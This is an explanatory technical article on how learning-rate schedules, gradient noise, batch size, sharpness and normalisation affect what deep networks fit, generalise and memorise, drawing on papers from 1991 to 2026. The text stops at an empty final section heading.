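# How learning-rate schedules change what deep networks fit, generalise and memorise

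## Learning rates, schedules and memorisation explained

A deep neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable values, called weights, that turns an input such as a photograph into an output such as the label "cat". Training changes the weights in many small steps until the outputs agree with a set of labelled examples. The learning rate, written η, sets the size of each step. Practitioners usually start with a large learning rate and reduce it during training, following a rule called a learning-rate schedule. This reduction is called decay or annealing.

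*How Does Learning Rate Decay Help Modern Neural Networks?* (You, Wang and colleagues, 2019) describes decay as a de facto technique, and its learning curves show the jump in accuracy shortly after each cut that most practitioners know. Researchers agree on the jump far more than on its cause. One difficulty is that a network can fit its training examples either by learning patterns that also hold for new examples or by memorising the answers it was given, and the training error looks the same in both cases.

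### The update rule

Training needs a measure of how wrong the network is. For one example x and weights w, call it the loss ℓ(x, w). The training loss is the average of ℓ over all training examples. Its gradient, written ∇, is the list of its slopes with respect to every weight, and since the gradient points uphill, each update moves the weights the opposite way. Goyal, Dollár and colleagues (2017), in *Accurate, Large Minibatch SGD*, write the standard update as

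wₜ₊₁ = wₜ − η · (1/n) · Σ ∇ℓ(x, wₜ)

where the sum runs over a *minibatch* of n examples. The number n is the *batch size*. If the minibatch is the whole training set, the method is full-batch gradient descent. That costs a complete pass through the data for every step, so practitioners nearly always estimate the gradient from a small random minibatch and call the method stochastic gradient descent, or SGD. The estimate contains some random error, and η multiplies the error along with everything else.

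An *epoch* is one pass through the training set. With 50,000 images and a batch size of 128, an epoch takes 391 updates, the last on a smaller batch. Software usually reshuffles the examples at the start of each epoch.

Most image networks also use *momentum*, which replaces the current gradient g with a running sum of past ones:

uₜ₊₁ = m · uₜ + g,  wₜ₊₁ = wₜ − η · uₜ₊₁

The momentum factor m is typically 0.9. If the gradient g stayed the same for many steps, the running sum would approach g/(1 − m), which is ten times g. Momentum therefore moves the weights much faster down a steady slope, while gradients that keep changing sign largely cancel. Some software instead includes the learning rate η in the running sum. Goyal and colleagues point out that the two versions agree only while η is constant, because after a change the sum still contains steps scaled by the old rate. They recommend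 a correction, but consider it less critical when the rate falls than when it rises.

### The common schedules

The examples below all start from η₀ = 0.1 and run for T = 200 epochs, with t the number of epochs completed.

| Schedule | Formula | Epoch 50 | Epoch 120 | Epoch 180 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | η₀ | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Step decay: divide by 10 at epochs 100 and 150 | η₀ · 0.1ᵏ after k cuts | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.001 |
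| Exponential: lose 3% per epoch | η₀ · 0.97ᵗ | 0.022 | 0.0026 | 0.0004 |
| Cosine to zero | ½ · η₀ · (1 + cos(πt/T)) | 0.085 | 0.035 | 0.0024 |
| Linear to zero | η₀ · (1 − t/T) | 0.075 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| Constant, then linear to zero from epoch S = 150 | η₀, then η₀ · (T − t)/(T − S) | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.04 |

Step decay was long the default schedule for training image models. ImageNet has about 1.28 million training photographs in 1,000 classes. Goyal and colleagues trained on it for 90 epochs and divided the learning rate by 10 at epochs 30, 60 and 80. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training and 10,000 test images of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes. A common recipe for it started with a learning rate of 0.1 and multiplied the rate by 0.2 at epochs 60, 120 and 160, giving 0.02, 0.004 and 0.0008.

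*SGDR* (Loshchilov and Hutter, 2016) introduced the cosine schedule as part of a scheme that repeatedly raises the learning rate again, a "warm restart". Cosine decay is now more often used without the restarts. In the paper's experiments on CIFAR-10, a single cosine decay over 200 epochs reached a median test error of 3.86%, against 4.13% for the better of two step schedules. The step schedule's test error also began to rise after about epoch 120, when its learning rate was cut for the second time.

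*Budgeted Training* (Li, Yumer and Ramanan, 2019) compared learning-rate schedules on CIFAR-10, using a ResNet-18, a starting rate of 0.1 and three runs per schedule. After 200 epochs, the constant rate gave 87.67% accuracy, step decay with two cuts 95.29%, cosine 95.52% and linear 95.63%. Decaying the rate raised accuracy by almost eight points, while the decaying schedules differed from each other by only a few tenths of a point. The paper reported each run's best validation accuracy at any epoch, so these figures don't show any worsening late in training.

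*Warm-up* raises the learning rate at the start of training. The linear version sets η = η_max · t/W over the first W updates, where t now counts updates. Goyal and colleagues needed it because they scaled the learning rate in proportion to the batch size, so going from 256 to 8,192 images per batch raised η from 0.1 to 3.2. Starting at 3.2 gave a validation error of 24.84%. Increasing the rate steadily from 0.1 to 3.2 over five epochs gave 23.74%, close to the 23.60% of the small-batch run. Training for five epochs at 0.1 and then jumping to 3.2 did worst, at 25.88%.

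*How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (2026) describes cosine decay as the standard before very large language-model training runs, with the drawback that the number of steps must be fixed in advance. The newer practice is warmup-stable-decay, in which the learning rate rises briefly, stays constant for a long stretch, and falls at the end. In *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Yano, Kiyono and colleagues (2026) use a linear decay over the last quarter of 80,000 updates. The decay can also take up a much smaller share of training. For the 8-billion-weight model in the *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026), the first and longer phase of training had 3,000,000 updates, with the rate rising to 0.0003 over the first 2,000 and decaying to zero over the last 100,000. The rate during that decay is proportional to one minus the square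 root of the fraction of the decay completed, so it is about 29% of its peak at the halfway point.

### Training error, test error and wrong labels

*Training error* is the share of training examples that the network classifies wrongly. *Test error* is the same measure on examples kept out of training. A network *generalises* to the extent that it does well on new examples. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) formally defines the *true risk* as the probability of misclassifying a randomly drawn example, and the *generalisation gap* as the difference between true risk and training error. Researchers use test error to estimate the true risk because they cannot observe it directly. A small gap does not by itself make a good classifier. For example, a network that guesses at random among ten classes has a gap close to zero because it is wrong about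 90% of the time on both sets.

*Label noise* means training examples whose given label is wrong. Large datasets already contain some, and researchers add more to study its effects. A network *interpolates* when it fits every training example exactly, including those with wrong labels. Deep networks often interpolate and still do well on new data. In classical statistics, a perfect fit to noisy data was considered a warning of *overfitting*, which means fitting chance features of the sample at the expense of accuracy on new examples.

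Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) showed in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* that standard networks can memorise random labels. They replaced every training label in CIFAR-10 with a random one and trained the networks without changing the learning-rate schedule or any other setting. A small version of the Inception network, with about 1.65 million weights, reached 100% training accuracy even though the labels had no relation to the images. Its test accuracy was 9.78%, about what random guessing would give. Trained on the true labels, also without the usual safeguards against overfitting, the same network reached 100% training accuracy and 85.75% test accuracy.

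The larger Inception V3 network also fitted random labels on ImageNet, getting 95.20% of more than a million training images right but only 0.11% of the test images. Networks also fitted images made of random pixels. To test partly random labels, Zhang and colleagues replaced each CIFAR-10 label with probability p by a class drawn uniformly at random. One draw in ten returns the original label, so p = 40% makes 36% of the labels wrong. At every p the networks fitted the whole training set, and test error rose steadily towards 90% as p increased. Random labels lengthened training only by a small constant factor. The only network that failed to fit random labels was a small AlexNet, an older design, trained with a penalty on large weights.

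The networks' size explains part of this. Zhang and colleagues proved that a two-layer network with 2n + d weights can reproduce any labelling of n examples with d input values each. For their CIFAR-10 images, cropped to 28 by 28 pixels in three colours, that is about 102,000 weights, a small fraction of the number in the Inception network.

Training error alone is therefore a poor guide to how well a network generalises. Two copies of one network, trained with the same schedule, can both reach 100% training accuracy even though only one makes useful predictions on new data. The result also undercut a common theoretical approach, which bounds the generalisation gap by the range of labellings that a class of models can fit. If the class can fit any labelling, the bound places no useful limit on the gap. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) stresses that this does not mean deep networks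 generalise badly. Explanations must consider more than the architecture, such as the data or the training algorithm.

*Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) argues that this behaviour is not peculiar to deep networks and that decades-old frameworks can explain much of it. Zhang and colleagues had found some evidence for that view. A kernel method, a much simpler kind of model, fitted the MNIST set of handwritten digits exactly and still had a test error of only 1.2%. But Sterkenburg and colleagues object that many newer accounts appeal to the "simplicity" of the solution that training finds, without a theorem connecting that kind of simplicity to good predictions.

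### What counts as memorisation

In their survey *Memorization in deep learning*, Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found no widely adopted definition of memorisation and noted that many papers use the word as a synonym for "fitting" or "learning". Here it means fitting a training example in a way that does not carry over to new examples.

*Does Learning Require Memorization?* (Feldman, 2019) defines a memorisation score for each training example. The score is the probability that a network gives the example its listed label after training on the full dataset, minus the same probability after training without that example. Both probabilities can be estimated by training many times. Suppose a photograph of a cat is labelled "truck". If networks trained on it always answer "truck", and networks trained without it answer "truck" 2% of the time, the score is 0.98. Examples that score above a threshold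 such as 0.5 count as memorised. A clearly visible cat labelled "cat" scores near zero, because the other cats in the dataset are enough for networks to label it correctly. Averaged over examples and over random choices of dataset, the score equals the expected generalisation gap.

Feldman's main point is that memorisation need not be harmful. Real data have a long tail of rare kinds of example, such as an unusual bird seen from an unusual angle, and a training set may hold just one of each. The only way to get the next one right is to remember the first. In a numerical illustration with 50,000 samples from a long-tailed distribution, about 17% of the samples appear only once, and an algorithm that does not fit them ends up roughly 7 percentage points worse than the best possible. These numbers come from a mathematical model, not from trained networks. In the same model, when a mislabelled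 example sits among many similar ones with correct labels, memorising the wrong label is unnecessary and can do damage. Experiments that add random label noise to CIFAR-10 mostly create examples of this kind.

### Sharpness and the limit on the step size

The learning rate also limits which solutions gradient descent can settle into. The simplest case has one weight w and a loss shaped like a parabola with its minimum at w*:

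L(w) = ½ · λ · (w − w*)²

The number λ is the second derivative, or curvature; a large λ means a narrow, steep valley. The slope at w is λ(w − w*), so one step of gradient descent gives w − ηλ(w − w*). Subtracting w* from both sides leaves

(new distance from the minimum) = (1 − ηλ) · (old distance)

Every step multiplies the distance by the same factor. The distance shrinks only if the factor lies between −1 and 1, which for positive η and λ means η < 2/λ. With λ = 20 the limit is 0.1. Starting at a distance of 1:

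| η | Factor 1 − 20η | After 1 step | After 2 steps | After 3 steps | After 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.64 | 0.51 | 0.11 |
| 0.09 | −0.8 | −0.8 | 0.64 | −0.51 | 0.11 |
| 0.11 | −1.2 | −1.2 | 1.44 | −1.73 | 6.19 |

At a learning rate of 0.01, the weight moves down one side of the valley towards the minimum. At 0.09, it jumps from side to side but approaches the minimum just as fast. At 0.11, each jump takes it further from the minimum.

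For a network with millions of weights, the curvature of the loss is described by a matrix called the *Hessian*, which contains the second derivatives of the loss for every pair of weights. Each eigenvector of this matrix is a direction, and its eigenvalue is the curvature along that direction. Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, show that on a quadratic loss each direction behaves like the one-weight case, independently of the others. They give an example with eigenvalues 20 and 1. At η = 0.11 the weights converge along the flat direction but diverge along the steep one, so the run as a whole diverges. A tiny learning rate would prevent this, but progress along the flat direction would be slow. Each step multiplies the remaining distance in that direction by 0.99 at η = 0.01 and by 0.91 at η = 0.09, so covering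 99% of the distance takes 459 steps at the lower rate and 49 at the higher.

The direction of highest curvature limits the learning rate. *Sharpness* here means the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian of the training loss, although other authors use the word for related quantities. The condition η < 2/λ means that sharpness must stay below 2/η, the *stability threshold*. Under the step schedule in which the learning rate starts at 0.1 and is divided by 10 at epochs 100 and 150, the threshold rises from 20 to 200 and then to 2,000. The common form of momentum raises it to (2 + 2m)/η, or 38 for η = 0.1 and m = 0.9. For comparison, You et al. measured top eigenvalues of around 200 in an image network after full-batch training on CIFAR-10.

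A real network's loss is only approximately quadratic, and only near a given point, so the threshold does not determine what happens once sharpness reaches it. In full-batch experiments, Cohen and colleagues found that sharpness then hovered near 2/η while the loss kept falling over time instead of diverging. They named this regime the edge of stability.

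## Decay as settling and as noise control, 1991 to 2018 and after

The condition η < 2/λ limits the learning rate but gives no reason to lower it during training. On a parabola with exact gradients, any constant rate below the limit brings the weight to the minimum. The two older explanations of decay start from the random error in minibatch gradients. In one, the error keeps the weights bouncing around a minimum until a lower rate lets them settle. In the other, the error helps early in training by carrying the weights past poor minima, and decay reduces its effect once they reach a good region.

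### Settling on a quadratic loss

Le Cun, Kanter and Solla (1991), in *Second Order Properties of Error Surfaces*, calculated the learning time of a single unit whose output is a weighted sum of its inputs. With a squared-error cost, its loss is exactly quadratic, and the Hessian is the matrix of average products of pairs of inputs. Each eigenvector direction of the Hessian behaves like the one-weight parabola. At a small learning rate η, the distance from the minimum along a direction with curvature λ shrinks by a factor of about 2.7 every 1/(ηλ) steps. Let λ_max and λ_min be the highest and lowest curvatures. If η = 1/λ_max, the distance along the flattest direction takes about λ_max/λ_min steps to shrink by that factor.

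Suppose the unit has 100 independent inputs, each with mean 1 and variance 1, and very many training examples. Then 99 directions have curvature 1 and one has curvature 101. The high-curvature direction limits the learning rate to about 0.01, so the other 99 need about 100 steps to reduce their distance from the minimum by a factor of 2.7. Subtracting the mean from every input makes all the curvatures equal 1, and one step at η = 1 then reaches the minimum. Le Cun and colleagues recommended centring inputs in this way. Their calculation gives no reason to decay the learning rate, because it includes no gradient noise.

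### The noise floor

Adding noise changes the result. Take the loss ½λw², with its minimum at zero, and suppose each gradient estimate contains a random error ε with mean zero and variance σ², independent from step to step. One update gives

wₜ₊₁ = (1 − ηλ)wₜ − ηε

Now square both sides and average over the random errors. The cross term vanishes because ε averages zero whatever the value of wₜ. This leaves

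E[wₜ₊₁²] = (1 − ηλ)² · E[wₜ²] + η²σ²

where E means the average. The first term shrinks at every step, while the second adds the same amount each time. They balance when

E[w²] = η²σ² / (1 − (1 − ηλ)²) = ησ² / (λ(2 − ηλ))

Multiplying by ½λ turns this into the expected loss above the minimum, the *noise floor*:

ησ² / (2(2 − ηλ))

With λ = σ = 1, the floor is 0.1/3.8, or about 0.026, at a learning rate of 0.1. At 0.01 it is 0.01/3.98, or about 0.0025, so cutting the rate tenfold lowers the floor about tenfold.

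Zhang, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Which Algorithmic Choices Matter at Which Batch Sizes?*, give the same formula for a minibatch of B examples, which divides σ² by B. They also give the expected loss along the way. After t steps, the gap between the loss and its floor is (1 − ηλ)²ᵗ times the gap at the start. Applied to a weight that starts at 10, where the loss is 50, the formula gives these values:

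| Learning rate | Step 50 | Step 100 | Step 200 | Step 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 throughout | 0.028 | 0.026 | 0.026 | 0.026 |
| 0.01 throughout | 18.3 | 6.7 | 0.90 | 0.0047 |
| 0.1 for 50 steps, then 0.01 | 0.028 | 0.012 | 0.0037 | 0.0025 |

The high rate reduces the loss quickly but then stalls. The low rate would eventually reach a lower loss but takes hundreds of steps to get near it. Starting with the high rate and then cutting it works better than using either rate throughout, and the drop in loss after the cut resembles the one in real training curves.

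When the loss has many directions, the steep ones reach their floor early, but a high rate is worth keeping while the flat ones are still descending. Zhang, Li and colleagues gave their model curvatures of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, to resemble measurements on real networks. Optimised schedules closed most of the gap between the number of steps needed at a constant rate and the theoretical minimum. Keeping a running average of the weights also lowered the floor without slowing the descent.

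The noisy quadratic model leaves out overfitting. Zhang, Li and colleagues deliberately drew fresh examples at every step, so there is no fixed training set to memorise and no difference between training and test loss. Once the loss has levelled off, cutting the learning rate can only lower it. If test error rises after a cut in a real network, the cause must be something the model leaves out.

### Descent on a smoothed loss

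A real network's loss has many minima, and a run that merely settles could settle into a bad one. Kleinberg, Li and Yuan (2018), in *An Alternative View*, showed how noise can prevent this. They split each SGD step in two. From the current weights xₜ, an exact gradient step leads to a point yₜ, and the random error ω then moves the weights from yₜ to yₜ − ηω. The next exact step starts from there, so on average the sequence of points yₜ follows the gradient of

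g(y) = E[f(y − ηω)]

where f is the training loss. The function g is f averaged over a neighbourhood whose size grows with the learning rate and the noise. Averaging fills in a dip much narrower than the neighbourhood and barely affects a wide valley.

Their theorem assumes that the downhill direction of the smoothed loss always points at least partly towards some target x*. With probability at least one half, SGD then comes close to x* and stays there for a long time. Its squared distance from x* is roughly ηr²/c, where r is the largest size of the gradient error and c measures how strongly the smoothed loss slopes down towards x*.

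This is a reason to start with a high rate and then cut it. A smaller η shrinks the region around x* but also smooths the loss less, so a run that starts with a small rate may get stuck in dips on the way. Near x*, the loss may be well behaved enough that light smoothing suffices. Kleinberg and colleagues illustrated this on a spiky one-dimensional function, with 100 runs per setting. With little noise, some runs got stuck in bad minima, and with a lot, they wandered at random. At an intermediate level, every run ended in a region around zero, mostly between −1.5 and 1.5. Restarting from there with less noise brought the runs closer to the minimum, and further reductions brought them closer still.

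Smoothing can also hide good minima. *Tackling benign nonconvexity with smoothing and stochastic gradients* (2022), a follow-up study, uses the function x² + 10x·sin(x), whose two lowest points lie near ±4.7. Plain gradient descent usually got stuck in poor minima, while noisy descent, averaged over 1,000 runs, escaped them. With enough smoothing only x² remains, and its minimum is at zero, where the original function is 0 rather than its lowest value of about −25.

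Kleinberg and colleagues trained a ResNet and a DenseNet, two kinds of image network, on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (a similar dataset with 100 classes). Each run lasted 300 epochs, with the rate divided by 10 at epochs 150 and 225. The downhill direction pointed partly towards the run's final weights at every epoch except at the start of DenseNet training on CIFAR-10. A third architecture, VGG, did not show this pattern.

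They also tested the timing of the cut. They trained small versions of the ResNet and DenseNet, with about 10,000 weights each, at a rate of 0.1, then started new 150-epoch runs at 0.01 from different epochs of that training. The later the cut, the lower the final training and validation loss and the farther the weights had travelled from their starting point. Networks this small have far fewer weights than CIFAR-10 has images, so the result gives little evidence about networks that can memorise the training set. In 2019, You et al. tested the settling account on larger networks, and their results went against it.

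### Raising the batch size instead of cutting the rate

If decay works by reducing noise, other ways of reducing noise, such as a larger batch, should work too. Five steps at learning rate η on batches of B examples process as many examples as one step at 5η on a batch of 5B. If the gradient hardly changes over the five small steps, both methods move the weights by 5η times the gradient on average. If a single example's gradient has variance σ², the random part of the movement has variance 5η²σ²/B over the five small steps and 25η²σ²/(5B), which is the same, for the large step. Per epoch, then, only the ratio η/B matters.

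Smith, Kindermans and colleagues (2017), in *Don't Decay the Learning Rate, Increase the Batch Size*, write the *noise scale* for a training set of N examples as

g = η · (N/B − 1) ≈ ηN/B

and divide it by 1 − m when SGD uses momentum. With η = 0.1, B = 128, m = 0.9 and the 50,000 images of CIFAR-10, the noise scale is about 390. Dividing the rate by five brings it down to 78, and so does multiplying the batch size by five. The noise floor behaves almost the same way. With λ = σ = 1 and a starting rate of 0.1, a tenfold larger batch lowers the floor to 0.0026, against 0.0025 for a tenfold lower rate.

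Smith and colleagues tested the equivalence with a wide ResNet on CIFAR-10. One schedule divided the rate by five at each of three points in training. Another kept the rate constant and multiplied the batch size by five at the same points. A hybrid raised the batch size at the first point and cut the rate at the other two. All three schedules produced almost identical training curves when plotted against epochs, including the sharp drops after the first two changes, and almost identical test curves. The result also held for SGD without momentum, for Nesterov momentum and for Adam, which scales the step separately for each weight.

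Larger batches mean fewer updates per epoch, so the same equivalence can shorten training. In a second experiment the batch size grew to at most 5,120, and after that the rate fell instead:

| Schedule on CIFAR-10 | Updates | Test accuracy | Median of five further runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate 0.1, divided by 5 at each step | about 80,000 | 94.3% | 94.3% |
| Batch size multiplied by 5 instead | about 29,000 | 94.4% | 94.2% |
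| The same, starting at rate 0.5 and batch size 640 | under 6,500 | 94.5% | 94.2% |
| The same, with momentum 0.98 and batch size 3,200 | under 2,500 | 93.3% | 93.5% |

All four schedules begin with the same noise scale, but the last one loses about a point of accuracy. Smith and colleagues attribute this to momentum's running sum of gradients, which takes much longer to build up and to forget old gradients when the momentum coefficient is 0.98.

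On ImageNet they trained an Inception-ResNet-V2 twice with each method. The two runs with a decaying rate reached 78.7% and 77.8% accuracy in about 14,000 updates, and the two with a growing batch reached 78.1% and 76.8% in under 6,000. The difference between methods is about as large as the difference between repeated runs. *AdaBatch* (2017) also argues that a growing batch can mimic decay. *Increasing Both Batch Size and Learning Rate Accelerates Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2024) proves that SGD with a growing batch converges at a rate of 1/√T in the number of steps T, even if the learning rate stays constant.

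Smith and colleagues interpreted decay as simulated annealing, a search method modelled on the cooling of metals. High noise lets the weights explore without getting trapped, and falling noise then refines the solution. In physics, slow cooling helps a system reach its lowest-energy state, which may be a sharp minimum, while cooling in abrupt steps can trap it in a higher but broader one. They suspected that this explains why step and cosine schedules had displaced smoother kinds of decay, but they did not test the idea. The batch-size experiments do not settle it either, because a larger batch would be equivalent to a lower rate whether decay helps by lowering the noise floor or by ending exploration at the right time.

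### Noise and memorised labels

The two accounts differ on whether noise changes which solution the network ends in. Jastrzębski, Kenton and colleagues (2017), in *Three Factors Influencing Minima in SGD*, argued that it does. Their starting point is close to the noise-floor formula. When ηλ is small, the floor is about ησ²/4. If the gradient noise is largest where the curvature is largest, so that σ² equals λ/B in every direction, adding up the directions gives

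expected loss ≈ η · Tr(H) / (4B)

where Tr(H), the trace of the Hessian, is the sum of its eigenvalues. For a given loss, a higher ratio η/B goes with a smaller trace and therefore a wider minimum.

Jastrzębski and colleagues made a second argument, which assumes that the noise is equally strong in every direction and that the run is long enough for its starting point not to matter. The probability of finding the weights at a given point then falls exponentially with the loss there divided by a temperature proportional to η/B. For example, a wide valley might have curvature 1, and a narrow one might have curvature 100 and a floor 0.01 lower. At a temperature of 0.002, the weights are about 15 times as likely to be in the narrow valley, but at 0.02 they are about six times as likely to be in the wide one. The researchers warned that these assumptions are too restrictive to carry over directly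 to practical training.

Their experiments therefore matter more. They trained four-layer networks on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small images of clothing, with learning rates from 0.005 to 0.1 and batch sizes from 25 to 1,000. They kept only the networks that reached about 100% training accuracy. Higher ratios of learning rate to batch size gave flatter minima and better validation accuracy, and different combinations with the same ratio gave similar accuracy.

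The memorisation experiment used the same ranges on MNIST, with a network of 256 hidden units. Jastrzębski and colleagues replaced 25% or 50% of the training labels with random ones, trained with momentum of 0 or 0.9, and ran each setting for 1,000 epochs. They compared the networks that had memorised the training set, defined as at least 99.9% accuracy on the randomly labelled examples. The ratio of learning rate to batch size varied 800-fold, from 0.000005 to 0.004. Networks trained at higher ratios did better on validation data at both levels of random labels, whether the extra noise came from a larger learning rate or a smaller batch. The size of the Hessian fell as the ratio rose (correlation −0.58).

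All the networks in this comparison had fitted practically every wrong label, but they performed differently on new data. So fitting a wrong label can do more or less damage to the rest of what the network has learned, and the noise level during training affects how much. The grid compares whole runs at different noise levels, though, so it does not show what happens when one run starts at a high ratio and drops to a low one, as is usual.

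Another experiment varied the noise within a run by repeatedly raising and lowering either the learning rate or the batch size while training a VGG-11 network on CIFAR-10. These cyclic schedules reached about 90% test accuracy, compared with 88.2% for a constant schedule. The largest Hessian eigenvalue was roughly 10 for the cyclic schedules and 19 for the constant one. Cycling the batch size worked as well as cycling the learning rate in steps, which suggests that noise caused the differences.

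The equivalence has limits. When Jastrzębski and colleagues increased the learning rate and batch size by the same factor, the learning curves stopped matching once the factor was large enough, and a smaller training set increased the mismatch. With large steps, the gradient no longer stays roughly constant between the points being compared.

### The dispute over flat minima

These results fitted Hochreiter and Schmidhuber's proposal from the 1990s that flat minima generalise better than sharp ones. The usual justification is that weights in a flat minimum need less precision, so they amount to a simpler description of the data. Experiments by Keskar and others then linked large-batch training to sharper minima and worse test accuracy. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025) splits the resulting explanation into two assumptions that could fail independently: that flat minima generalise better,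 and that gradient descent favours minima that take up a large volume, which tend to be flat.

Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*, disputed the first assumption. Many networks use rectified units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. Multiplying the weights into such a unit by 10 and dividing the weights out of it by 10 changes the curvature of the loss but leaves the network's output the same for every input.

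A network with one such unit and two weights a and b shows the effect. Trained on a single example with input 1 and target 1, it has the loss ½(ab − 1)² while a is positive. At a minimum, ab = 1 and the largest Hessian eigenvalue is a² + b², which is 2 when a = b = 1 and 100.01 when a = 10 and b = 0.1. Both settings compute the same function, so they generalise equally well, but the second is about fifty times as sharp. Dinh and colleagues proved that this kind of rescaling can make the largest eigenvalue arbitrarily large for any minimum with a non-zero Hessian. Another common measure of flatness, the volume of the region around a minimum where the loss stays low, is infinite for every minimum of such networks.

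Jastrzębski and colleagues replied that sharp copies of good solutions may exist without SGD ever finding them. The minima that SGD reaches at high noise are wider and tend to generalise better. Other researchers built measures of flatness that do not change under rescaling and used them to recover the link between flatness and generalisation.

That repair has not worked in every case. Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis (2025), in *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima*, applied two such measures to several image networks and datasets. Among networks trained without regularisation (methods that discourage overfitting), flatter minima had smaller generalisation gaps. Regularised networks often ended in sharper minima and still generalised better, even when trained with sharpness-aware minimisation, an optimiser designed to seek flat regions. In small artificial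 problems, classes that lay closer together required a tighter decision boundary and gave a sharper minimum, though the network still classified new points perfectly. Sharpness can therefore reflect the task as well as memorisation.

*Flatness and Generalization* (2026) cites a 2020 benchmark that found a strong correlation between flatness and generalisation in most cases, and a 2023 study that found a high one only for particular combinations of architecture and dataset. *Flat Minima and Generalization* (2025) shows that flat minima can generalise poorly even in convex problems, which are much simpler than neural networks. By contrast, *Rényi Sharpness* (2025) proposes a new measure that it reports correlates strongly with generalisation. At present, flatness is a useful clue when comparing similar runs of one network, but a poor guide across different networks or kinds of regularisation.

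A separate objection is that networks can generalise well without minibatch noise. In *Stochastic Training is Not Necessary for Generalization*, Geiping, Goldblum and colleagues (2021) trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with all 50,000 images in every batch, and it reached 95.68% validation accuracy, comparable to a strong minibatch baseline. That run still used random data augmentation, which alters the images slightly each time the network sees them, but a version with no randomness in its gradients also passed 95%.

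Ordinary full-batch training did much worse, ending in sharp solutions that neither trained nor generalised well. Geiping and colleagues needed many more steps than usual, a cap on the length of the gradient, and an explicit penalty. The penalty comes from earlier analyses of minibatch SGD at learning rates too large to treat as infinitesimal. On average, SGD behaves approximately as if it were minimising

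L(w) + (η / 4M) · Σ ‖∇L_b(w)‖²

where the sum runs over the M minibatches in the training set and ‖∇L_b‖ is the length of the gradient on minibatch b. The extra term is small only where every minibatch separately has a small gradient. It disfavours weights at which the gradients of different minibatches are large but cancel out.

Gradient noise is therefore not necessary for good generalisation, but Geiping and colleagues' recipe depends on reproducing one of its side effects. The penalty is proportional to η, so cutting the learning rate weakens it as well as lowering the noise floor.

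### Normalisation and the effective learning rate

So far η has meant the number in the schedule, but in most modern networks the weights behave as if they had a different learning rate. This is because of *normalisation layers*, which rescale the signals inside a network to a standard range. Batch normalisation does this using the mean and variance over a minibatch. Once a layer's output is normalised, doubling all the weights that feed into it does not change the normalised output, so the loss depends only on the direction of the weight vector w, not on its length ‖w‖.

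Doubling the length of the weight vector then halves the gradient, and a step half as large turns a vector twice as long only a quarter as far. The direction of the weights therefore moves with an *effective learning rate* of η/‖w‖². With η = 0.1, the effective rate is 0.1 when the length is 1 and 0.001 when it is 10.

The length changes during training as well. The gradient of such a loss is always perpendicular to w, so every step makes the vector slightly longer. *Weight decay* works against this growth by shrinking all weights by a small fraction at each update. Li, Lyu and Arora (2020), in *Reconciling Modern Deep Learning with Traditional Optimization Analyses*, worked out how the two balance. Write δ for the weight decay factor, so that each update shrinks the weights by the fraction ηδ, and s for the typical length of the noisy gradient when ‖w‖ = 1. Each step adds about η²s²/‖w‖²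 to ‖w‖², and weight decay removes about 2ηδ‖w‖². Setting the two equal gives

effective learning rate = η/‖w‖² = √(2ηδ) / s

In the long run, the effective rate depends on the square root of ηδ, a product that Li, Lyu and Arora call the *intrinsic learning rate*.

With η = 0.1, δ = 0.0005 and s = 1, the balanced effective rate is 0.01 and ‖w‖² is 10. Cutting η to 0.01 immediately lowers the effective rate tenfold, to 0.001, because the length of the weights has not yet changed. The weights then slowly shrink and the effective rate climbs back to about 0.0032, so the tenfold cut in η eventually becomes only about a threefold cut in the effective rate. In their equations, recovery takes about 1/(4ηδ) steps, which here is 50,000 steps, or 128 epochs at a batch size of 128. After a phase of 50 epochs, the effective rate would still be near 0.0012.

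Li, Lyu and Arora used this to explain why error often falls right after a learning-rate cut and then slowly rises. At first the effective rate is very low and the network settles into a nearby basin. As the weights shrink, the effective rate and the noise grow back. This is one reason practitioners usually stop soon after the last cut. Part of the rise in test error after decay can therefore come from the returning noise rather than memorisation.

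The weights do not seem to settle in the way the older account assumed. If SGD were moving around a single minimum, the distance between the weights at two epochs would level off as the epochs got farther apart. Li, Lyu and Arora found that it kept growing, although the network's predictions did reach a steady state. They trained a 32-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 under five random schedules for 500 epochs, then gave all five runs the same learning rate and weight decay. The runs converged to similar training and test accuracy. After a final learning-rate cut at epoch 1,000, with weight decay switched off, all reached the same best test accuracy of about 95%.

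They also trained with a starting rate of 0.001, a hundredth of the usual 0.1, and cut it once more at epoch 5,000. With this much longer training, the network matched the accuracy of the normal schedule, so in this setting the large initial rate mainly saved time. Without weight decay, however, the weights of a normalised network only grow, so even a constant learning rate acts like a decaying one.

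In *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System*, Li and Maddison (2026) bring the effective rate back into the noisy quadratic model and extend the model to predict the test loss of language models from their size, the batch size and the number of updates. The predicted loss has four parts: an unavoidable minimum, a part due to limited model size, the distance still to descend, and a noise term that corresponds to the floor derived above. They fitted the model to small training runs and tested it on runs with up to about 1,000 times as much computation. Its average error on those runs was 2.5 × 10⁻⁵, against 9.0 × 10⁻⁵ for the widely used Chinchilla formula, which ignores batch size.

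The noisy quadratic model worked well for small batches only after Li and Maddison made the learning rate proportional to 1/‖w‖², to account for the normalisation layers in language models. *The Best Optimizer Depends on Batch Size* (2026) also uses the model, to compare optimisers at each batch size for a fixed amount of training data. The model still predicts the effect of the learning rate less well. In Li and Maddison's early experiments, changing the starting rate altered the predicted loss more than the language models' actual loss.

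## Wrong labels and the learning rate, 2017 to 2026

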